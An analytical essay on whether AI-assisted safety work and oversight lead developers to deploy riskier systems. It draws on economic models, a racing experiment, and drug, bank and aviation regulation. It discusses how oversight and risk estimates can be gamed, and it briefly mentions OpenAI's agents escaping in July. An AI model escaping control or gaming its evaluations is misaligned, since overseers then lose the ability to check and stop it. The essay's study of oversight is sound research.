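If doubling the safety work halves the risk per unit of capability, the change in total risk depends on how much more capability the developer then adds.

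A developer with k = 1 thinks a world without AI is better than a catastrophe, as most people presumably do. When the risk per unit of capability halves, it wants its total payoff, k + C, to double from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, capability (C) has to triple from 1 to 3. Tripling capability at half the risk per unit raises the total risk, so the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%.

With k = 0, the developer sees a world without AI as no better than a catastrophe. Its whole payoff comes from capability, so it doubles capability and survival stays at 37%. With k = −1, it sees a world without AI as worse than a catastrophe. It was already taking enormous risks, and it raises capability by only two thirds, so part of the safety gain remains and survival rises from 22% to 29%.

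The most sensible of these three developers has the largest offset, but it is also the safest both before and after the improvement. A reckless developer can have a small offset because it was already doing nearly everything it wanted.

Each of these developers has chosen correctly given its own preferences. When k = 1, the developer's expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9 because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety.

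In the last row, the developer has no use for capability above 1, perhaps because it has run out of computing power or customers want nothing stronger. It was already at that limit, so the whole improvement goes toward raising survival, from 61% to 78%.

Trammell thinks aviation shows both patterns. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer people would die in crashes. Making planes safe enough to use therefore led to more crashes at first. But passengers gain little from a pilot who flies recklessly, so later improvements made each flight much safer. Trammell expects this U shape to be typical, with survival falling and then recovering as S rises. With k = 1 and a limit of 3 on capability, survival is 100% when S is 1, falls to 61% when S is 2 and 47% when S is 4, and recovers to 69% when S is 8.

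The figures depend on the formula for survival. If it is 1 − C²/S instead, survival for a developer with k = 0 again returns to its starting level, which is now 67%. With k = 1, survival falls from 85% to 81%, an offset of about 150%. Both formulas assume that safety work is at least as useful for very capable systems as for modest ones. If safety work mostly helps with a modest system that the developer was going to deploy anyway, the developer has less reason to deploy a more capable one. Trammell therefore suggests favouring that kind of safety work, other things being equal.

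He also expects developers to give back only part of a safety gain in most real cases, because limits on capability often constrain them and they take time to respond, during which everyone is safer. However, the model leaves out any cut in developers' own safety work.

### What oversight changes

In the model, safety work makes the system itself safer. Oversight sometimes does this, for example when a tester finds a fault and the developer fixes it. But oversight can also merely reassure people, expose a danger they had missed, or limit the system's capabilities. These forms of oversight have very different effects, even on the same developer.

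The developer with k = 1 and S = 2 chooses a capability of 1 and has a 61% chance of survival. If an auditor wrongly convinces it that S is 4, it raises capability to 3 while true safety stays the same. Survival then drops to 22%, compared with 47% if the improvement were real. If a good test corrects the false belief, the developer cuts capability back to 1 and survival returns to 61%. A regulator could also raise survival from 61% to 78% by capping capability at 0.5, without changing safety.

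Risk compensation is a danger when oversight makes systems safer or makes people think they are safer. Oversight that exposes a danger or caps capability pushes developers to deploy more slowly. The same test can have either effect, because it may expose a fault in one model and reassure everyone about the next, and nobody knows the result in advance.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats a developer as safe as long as it can safely handle more capability than it has built. Evaluators track both levels, but their work loses much of its value if nobody can stop an unsafe system. Some developers may also ignore the evaluators. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research, while their leaders' values protect cautious labs from the same pressure.

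If AI makes a test faster but no better, the systems are no safer and nobody has learned anything new about them, but the developer may no longer have to wait. In the model, a developer with k = 1 and S = 4 wants a capability of 3. If a testing queue limits capability to 1, survival is 78%. If faster testing clears the queue, capability rises to 3 and survival falls to 47%. The queue had been an unintended cap on capability. Strictly speaking, the fall in survival is not risk compensation, because nothing had become safer.

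### Do developers hold back at all?

One objection is that AI companies hold back very little. A developer compensates for a safety gain only if it would go further when less worried. If companies are already going as fast as money and computing power allow, they have no restraint to give up, and safety work makes everyone safer. The capped row of the table shows this case.

Trammell largely agrees about the present. When he presented the model, he wrote that safety concerns were not holding capabilities much below the level developers would otherwise choose. But he thinks this could well change once AI offers enormous benefits along with a large risk of disaster. Developers would then have much more to gain from each advance in capabilities and a better reason to hesitate, so an improvement in safety could make them speed up a lot.

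Developers' conduct in 2026 mostly supports the objection. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord is voluntary and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

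AI developers have shown some restraint. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped in July. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department as a sign that cautious labs may refuse very profitable contracts on safety grounds. Better oversight could shorten a pause like OpenAI's, because the company could reassure itself sooner. Developers could therefore already give back some of a safety gain, but probably not much, since most of them seem to be moving nearly as fast as they can most of the time.

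This would change if a law held developers well below the pace they would choose for themselves. Trammell expects large offsets in that situation, provided that officials let developers speed up again.

Another reply to Trammell is that developers disagree about risk. If several are holding back, the one that sees the least danger will go ahead first, so a single badly mistaken developer can undo everyone else's caution. A lot of safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI is and how much each safeguard helps. This research could make the world safer even if developers compensate heavily for other improvements. Trammell accepts the point and treats risk compensation as a reason to keep doing such research.

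### Adding rivals

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to move faster. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which companies trade safety against performance, and each level of safety limits the performance a company can reach. A breakthrough in safety research raises safety at any given performance, but it also lets a company choose higher performance at a risk it already accepts. A company that wants to beat its rivals will choose the higher performance.

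Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, illustrates this with a hypothetical example. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. In the model, this can happen even if no one misuses or ignores the discovery, because competition alone can lead companies to cancel the whole gain by taking more risk.

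The exception is a company at its "performance boundary", where any further performance would be prohibitively expensive. Such a company cannot easily turn extra safety into performance, so the improvement reduces risk. Careless companies are likely to be at the boundary already, while careful ones have more room to speed up. A small safety improvement may therefore not reduce risk among careful companies, and only one large enough to bring them to the boundary is sure to help.

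This agrees with Trammell's capped case. But Modeling Cooperation considers an offset above 100% highly unlikely in practice, because in their model it requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race. In Trammell's model, it is the normal result when k is positive and capability is far from its limit. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a safety technique that works on today's AI systems will also work on much stronger ones. If it won't, and developers know this, they have less reason to build the stronger ones sooner.

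Governments may face similar choices. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both. A more capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. When the states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, compensation weakens or even reverses the benefit of making those versions safer. Bitter enemies are more likely to be taking the greatest risks already, so safety research is more likely to help them. Still, more hostility never lowers the risk of disaster in the model, and often raises it.

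The number of firms matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

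AI tools that save developers staff time or computing power effectively give each firm more resources. In this model, more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner. They also make it safer when it arrives if the market has few firms, but more dangerous if the market is crowded. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. A tool that reduces the staff time or computing power needed for both testing and capability research could therefore raise or lower safety.

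Gan's model is the most useful here because it quantifies the offset. In it, three labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the labs race at full speed. Each lab spends half of its computing power on capability research.

Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If labs kept to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%, which offsets about a quarter of the safety gain. For productivity improvements of up to 100%, the offset ranges from 26% to 34%.

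One likely reason the offset is so much smaller than in Trammell's model is that Gan's labs gain less and less from going faster. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles its pace, and winning sooner does not increase the prize. Gan assumed many of the inputs and fitted others to the scenario, so the 26–34% range is not a measurement. But the model does show that competition alone does not imply a full offset.

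A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Binding all three labs to the same restriction would lower that chance by about four times as much. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, because in their model a credible promise to go slower leads competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small cut, depending on how large the prize is compared with what a lab would be worth without it.

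Oversight can also affect a race by revealing who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that when states learn their rivals' capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or drastically cut safety to win if they are nearly level. Auditors who publish detailed capability results could have either effect on AI companies, even if every result is accurate.

### An experiment on racing

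These models assume that people respond to incentives in a calculated way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The analysis covered 338 people.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player who chose Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and the players split the prize if they tied.

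A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

If people compensate for safety, they should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk is lower. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, a comparison they had planned in advance. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10% group. From the second round on, players in the riskier groups chose Unsafe somewhat less often than players in the 10% group, but not significantly so.

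The rival's last choice mattered more. For a player who was tied in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The researchers looked for these effects only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

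The game also leaves out the danger to others that makes AI risk so contentious. Still, the planned comparison is a useful check on the models. Cutting the maximum risk by a third produced no detectable compensation, perhaps because players paid more attention to each other than to the risk. A company in a close race might likewise respond more to a rival's next release than to its own improved safety.

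### Safety that postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can be harmful even if nobody takes more risk in response. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher before she falls. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would break a few bones if she fell now but might die if she fell from higher up.

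Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

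These premises imply that we should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them does not make them more dangerous over time.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, and a safety measure delays the failure from year two to year four. The damage is then four times as great, so the measure does harm if failure is certain either way. But if the measure also cuts the chance that AI ever fails from 100% to 20%, expected damage falls by a fifth. A cut to 25% would leave expected damage unchanged.

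Cappelen and his co-authors call this kind of reply Optimism and give three reasons to doubt it. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, including the regulators who write the rules. Near-perfect safety requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if AI strengthens both safety and the capacity for harm, even a brief period in which the capacity for harm exceeds safety could be disastrous.

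These are good reasons to expect some failures, but not to be certain that one will kill thousands. Cappelen and his co-authors also suggest that the potential damage may grow without limit, in which case safety would have to become almost perfect to keep up. But if human extinction is roughly the worst outcome, the damage stops growing once AI can cause it, and delaying the failure then gives people more years of life. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by enslaving and torturing people forever.

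In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and Hawthorne, now writing with Simon Goldstein, defend several challenges to the idea that humanity will survive by aligning AI with human values, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that they have not substantiated the claim that extremely powerful AI will come into destructive conflict with humanity. Without a claim like this, it is hard to see why failure should be certain.

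Another reply is that people can limit the damage when a failure happens, as a safety net does when a climber falls. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that measures to limit damage may also delay failure. But they concede that some measures are good at both preventing failure and limiting damage. Handles fixed to the cliff would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slipped, so they might be worthwhile even if she climbed higher.

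People may also learn from failure. Cappelen and his co-authors consider a version of this reply, that a bigger first failure teaches more, and answer that whatever makes safety harmful on one climb makes it harmful on the next. But people can learn from failures much smaller than 10,000 deaths. The escape of OpenAI's agents, for example, was enough to prompt a pause. This suggests distinguishing safety measures that leave small failures visible from those that hide them until a large one occurs, which are much more like the chalk in the climbing example.

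The third premise is also open to doubt. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader of *AI safety* objected that the argument overlooks the main measure many people want, a pause or halt in AI development. A pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so a later failure need not be worse. Another reader said that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising way to align their systems. If so, withholding alignment methods would not stop them. This reader still found the argument excellent and thought it applied to the alignment methods they had proposed.

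Cappelen and his co-authors do not conclude that people should abandon safety. They mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view, and either would limit how capable AI can become. If every passed test permits a more powerful system while the chance of an eventual disaster stays the same, AI-assisted oversight can delay a failure but make it worse. Better oversight can delay a failure without making it worse if permitted capability does not rise with each passed test.

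## What happened when earlier regulators became faster or better informed?

The worry about AI-assisted oversight rests partly on a prediction that regulators will permit more once their tools improve. We can test this prediction against the record of older regulators, though not with studies of drivers. In US drug review, bank capital rules and air traffic control, the authorities used at least part of an improvement in oversight to increase speed or capacity. Brazil's central bank, by contrast, used better information only to supervise banks more closely.

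### Drug review with deadlines

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no binding deadline for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the reviewers worked to deadlines. The FDA had to act on 90% of applications by the deadline, which was six months for priority drugs and 12 months (later 10) for the rest. The law did not force the FDA to approve a drug it doubted, because it could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of deficiencies.

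Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, report that drug approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and they credit the law with about two thirds of the drop. Extra staff probably explain much of this drop. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added, and that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. The FDA could have used the new staff to examine each drug more closely, but Congress had decided in advance that much of the gain would go to faster reviews.

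In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that about 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious, or left the market for safety reasons. The figure for other drugs was 3%. The FDA replied that the deadlines were guidelines that managers could miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, which lowered the ratio between the groups from almost five to three.

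*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up covering a longer period, found that the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. Once the six-month deadline existed, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the rate fell again after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for the others, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and its margin of error runs from about 1.5 to more than 30.

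Carpenter and his co-authors suspect that the deadlines left less time for the last stage of review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of a drug's label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. The FDA could legally miss a deadline, but missing too many put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. A late decision was also visible immediately, while the harm from a hasty one might take years to appear.

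The difference between the groups may instead reflect how difficult the applications were. Difficult applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and the drugs themselves may also be more dangerous. Carpenter and his co-authors tried to account for this by comparing similar drugs. Their comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study still contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they cleaned the data and allowed for those explanations, the link between time constraints and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was not a neutral party, since he was an FDA economist who had also written the agency's 2008 reply, but their reanalysis still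 leaves the effect in doubt.

*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compared drugs approved before and after the law and found no statistically significant difference in the share that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons. That share was about 2–3% in both periods.

This result is compatible with Carpenter's. If deadlines caused the whole gap in his corrected figures, they accounted for about nine extra drugs with serious problems out of 314, and some of those drugs received a warning but stayed on the market. A comparison of withdrawals could easily miss such a small number. The extra staff may also have improved the reviews that weren't close to a deadline.

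The argument for the law is that patients got useful drugs sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while the drugs later withdrawn took away at most 56,000. To get the second figure, they assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the withdrawn drugs without the law, and that those drugs had helped nobody. On these estimates, the law did much more good than harm, even under those pessimistic assumptions.

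However, these numbers are less certain than they look. Philipson and his co-authors used sales to estimate that earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to companies and consumers, then divided by $100,000 per year of life. They did not count patients whose lives the drugs had extended. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), also considers a value of $300,000 per year of life. At that value, the gain shrinks to between 47,000 and 103,000 years of life, which is no longer clearly above the loss.

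The estimate of the loss is also less certain than "upper bound" implies, because it relies on deaths that people reported to the FDA. Carpenter and his co-authors note that most experts think this reporting system misses a great deal. The arthritis drug Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004, shows how much this can matter. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If only a tenth of those patients died, and each lost ten years, patients lost at least 88,000 years of life to Vioxx alone. The FDA might have approved Vioxx on a slower schedule too, so the law didn't necessarily cause this loss. But a regulator can improve its average decision and still do more harm overall if it makes one very bad mistake.

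Drug review is the closest of the four cases to an agency using AI to work faster. It suggests that speed does less damage when it comes from added capacity than when it comes from a deadline tied to money. Even informal deadlines may cause problems. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) describes laxer screening of drugs approved at the end of a month or year, when no law requires a decision. It proposes that agencies spread approvals more evenly, or review some drugs from busy periods again before they reach patients. An AI regulator could likewise give models it approved in a rush a second review before release.

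### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set a minimum. Under the international rules known as Basel I, they sorted loans into a few broad categories and required the same capital for every loan in a category, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a risky one.

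The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. The most important estimate was the probability that the borrower would default within a year. A lower probability meant the bank had to hold less capital against the loan, so a bank that could show its loans were safe could lend more with the same money from its owners. Supervisors had to approve each model, and many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

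In principle, better measurement of risk would lead banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether this happened in Germany, using records of individual loans. Banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. A company could therefore have loans from two banks, with the capital requirement for one loan based on the bank's own risk estimate and the requirement for the other not yet based on it. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default in the next year, so their estimates should have been about equal.

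Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower for the same company in the same year when the estimate affected capital requirements than when it did not. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. The estimates also proved too low. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig), an earlier version of the study, put actual default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point above the predictions. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or 76% more than they had to hold.

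The banks' estimates showed this bias only where capital requirements depended on them, and the pattern lasted through a downturn and a recovery, until the data ended in 2012. Inexperience with new models and surprise at the financial crisis are therefore unlikely to explain it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Underreporting was worst among banks that were short of capital, which gained most from it. It was also worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

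The bias came mostly from new lending. Loans that banks made in the year after the reform defaulted more often, relative to the banks' estimates, than loans from the year before. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A supervisor could test a model on past loans, find it accurate, and approve it even though it would fail on future ones.

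Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Their new loans were at least as risky as loans under the old approach but had less capital behind them. For those loans, the more sophisticated rule gave less protection than the crude one, an offset above 100%. Behn and his co-authors did not estimate whether the whole reform made banks more likely to fail, and they leave open whether the extra lending was worth the added risk. The next version of the rules, Basel III, kept the models but added corrective measures.

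This is the most worrying of the four cases for anyone who wants to let AI developers go faster when measured risk falls. A risk ceiling, for example, would give developers the same incentive if they supplied the risk estimates themselves. AI tools could make those estimates far more detailed without making them more honest, and the detail would make them harder for outsiders to check. Only the largest banks could afford the models, so the rule favoured the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Large AI developers may likewise find it easiest to produce elaborate evidence of safety.

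The researchers in the German study could detect the bias because some estimates had no effect on what the bank was allowed to do. An AI regulator could similarly ask developers or assessors for some estimates that won't affect whether a model may be released, and compare them with the estimates that will. If the estimates that affect release are consistently more favourable, that suggests bias.

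### Aircraft that fly closer together

Aircraft at high altitude used to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically because altimeters were too inaccurate there for anything less. As altimeters improved, aviation authorities halved the distance to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, a change known as the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). This raised the number of usable flight levels from seven to 13, so more aircraft could fly at heights where they burn less fuel. When Africa was preparing for the change, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, called it the cheapest way to cope with growing traffic (ICAO, 2008).

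The authorities openly used a safety improvement to increase capacity, as a proposal to use better oversight to justify faster AI deployment would. But they also set a limit on the resulting danger: no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from aircraft losing their vertical separation. At that rate, 100 million flight hours a year would bring one fatal accident every two years on average.

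ICAO divides the risk into two parts. Technical risk comes from equipment that fails to hold an aircraft at its assigned height, and it may account for at most half of the target. Operational risk comes from human mistakes, such as a controller clearing an aircraft to the wrong level or a pilot mishearing an instruction. Regional agencies estimate both with a mathematical model. They measure how accurately aircraft hold their height, collect reports of large deviations, and sample traffic every December.

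Before the new separation took effect in Africa and the Indian Ocean, Moek and Smeltink (2007), in *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM*, estimated the collision risk there and compared it with both the technical limit and the overall target. In Europe, monitoring continued after the change. In *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (2004), EUROCONTROL set out to show, with argument and evidence, that the new separation still met the criteria in the original safety case.

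Technical risk has been very low where recent figures are available. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment* puts technical risk in the airspace the agency monitored in 2023 at 0.1 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, 4% of the limit. Operational risk was 1.41, so human error made up more than 90% of the total. Perfect altimeters would have reduced the total only from 1.51 to 1.41.

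Human error has been harder to control. SKYbrary's *Operational Error in European RVSM Airspace* (2022) reports that monitoring in Europe in 2007 found a continued increase in aircraft flying at incorrect levels because of mistakes by controllers, crews and flight planners. PARMO, the agency that monitors the risk over the Pacific, estimated that it was above the target in 2024, when aircraft there spent 880 minutes at the wrong level in 90 incidents. Part of North East Asia met the target that year despite 123 incidents. NAARMO, the North American monitoring agency, also estimated a risk above the target for 2023, although the 63 incidents it counted lasted only 48 minutes in all. The number of incidents is therefore a poor guide to the risk, which also depends on how long each one lasts and how much traffic is nearby.

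These figures show that meeting the target once did not guarantee meeting it later. They don't show whether flying became more or less dangerous when the separation changed, because that would require comparable estimates from before the change. There is good reason to think the change made human error more dangerous, because an aircraft that strays by 1,000 feet now ends up on a level that other aircraft are using, rather than between two levels in use as it did with the old spacing.

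The old 2,000-foot separation had therefore protected against both inaccurate altimeters and human error, and only the altimeters had improved. Time set aside for reviewing an AI model may also serve more than one purpose, since it lets evaluators run tests and gives outsiders time to object and staff time to notice something odd. If a regulator shortens the review by all the time AI saves on testing, it may lose protection it did not know the review provided.

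Aviation regulators had advantages that AI regulators lack. Aircraft stray from their assigned altitudes often enough for agencies to count the cases and estimate the risk of collision, even though collisions are extremely rare. The engineers also knew what kind of accident they were trying to prevent. Nobody has a similarly well-tested model for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe from minor incidents, so an equally precise safety target for AI would be much less trustworthy.

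### Bank supervision in Brazil

Better oversight can also make companies more careful. The Central Bank of Brazil was an early user of supervisory technology, or SupTech, which helps supervisors find the banks most likely to have problems. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik use the central bank's records to study what banks did after the technology led supervisors to act.

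The banks revealed inconsistencies in how they had reported credit risk, and they cut lending to less creditworthy companies. Behn and his co-authors found the reverse in Germany, where banks understated their risks and expanded. Some of the weaker companies presumably had good uses for the money, but Degryse and colleagues describe the effects of the cut on those companies as small.

The central bank seems to have achieved this largely by persuasion. In *Technological innovation in bank supervision*, a summary of the research, Degryse and colleagues argue that the supervisors' actions taught banks what the regulator expected and how much it could see. A bank that learns its supervisor can spot an inconsistent report has a reason to correct its other reports before anyone asks. Better oversight would then make the bank more careful, which is roughly the opposite of risk compensation.

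The result is encouraging for AI-assisted oversight, but it has limits. The study measures lending to weaker companies rather than bank failures, and one of its authors works at the central bank whose technology it assesses. Persuasion also works partly because the persuader has powers it can use if persuasion fails. A bank must deal with its central bank for as long as it exists, while many AI evaluators have access to a model only because the developer allows it. Banks might also eventually learn which patterns the technology can detect, and take risks that it misses.

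In Germany, a bank that reported lower risk could hold less capital. In Brazil, a bank that satisfied its supervisor, the central bank, avoided further attention but did not earn permission to lend more. Better information therefore gave Brazilian banks a reason to be careful without giving them a new reward for appearing safe.

### Why the results differed

| | Who measured the risk | Did a deadline bind the overseer? | Could the overseer withdraw the permission? |
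|---|---|---|---|
| US drug review | Companies ran trials and the FDA reviewed them | Yes, with fees at stake | Yes, for each drug, but only after patients had taken it |
| Bank capital in Germany | The banks, with models that supervisors approved | No, supervisors could delay a model until satisfied | In principle, though Basel III kept the models |
| Aircraft separation | Regional agencies, partly from reports by air traffic services | No, the target had to be met whatever the date | In principle, by giving up six flight levels |
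| SupTech in Brazil | Supervisors, who checked the banks' own reports | No, nothing was waiting for approval | The central bank gave no new permission |

Four cases are too few to give an average offset, and researchers measured harm differently in each. The cases can still help distinguish causes that are easy to confuse.

German supervisors had no deadline and held models back until they were comfortable with them, but the models still understated risk. Removing deadlines from AI oversight would therefore not be enough if developers could influence the measurements. The FDA, by contrast, reviewed the evidence itself, but its budget depended partly on meeting deadlines. An agency that used AI to speed up its work could have both problems if it relied on developers' own test results and promised them quick decisions.

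Regulators can seldom measure everything themselves. Aviation agencies measure an aircraft's height, but they learn about many human errors only because air traffic services report them. A region that reports honestly may look more dangerous than one that hides its mistakes. Perhaps for this reason, the Australian agency assesses reporting culture along with risk. AI regulators that depend on companies to report incidents should expect the same problem, particularly if a bad report slows a company down.

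Permissions are also harder to withdraw in practice than on paper. Airlines have built schedules around the new flight levels, and banks have made loans based on lower capital requirements, so reversing either change would disrupt much more than the regulator originally permitted. Over the Pacific, aircraft were still flying 1,000 feet apart in a year when the estimated risk was above the target. The FDA has an easier task because it can remove one drug without affecting the others. An AI regulator could similarly order a company to stop offering a model, but only if the company still controlled it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, no regulator can recall every copy.

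## What is the time AI saves in oversight used for today?

Overseers who save time with AI can approve things sooner, examine them more closely or take on more work. AI developers and government agencies have mostly described their plans and published few before-and-after figures. Software companies record every change to their code and who checked it, so they provide the best measurements. In the most detailed of these records, new work arrived faster than reviewers could handle it, and AI took over checks that people used to do.

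### AI developers

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards those models need. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to scale too. OpenAI had built automated evaluations that could "keep up with this faster cadence", but experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that these evaluations measured the right things.

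According to OpenAI, releases sped up first, and automated tests kept testing from slowing them down. The order may not matter much for safety, because faster testing removes an unintended limit on releases in both cases.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently got only days to evaluate the company's models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the testing as less thorough than before. GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while testers had days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

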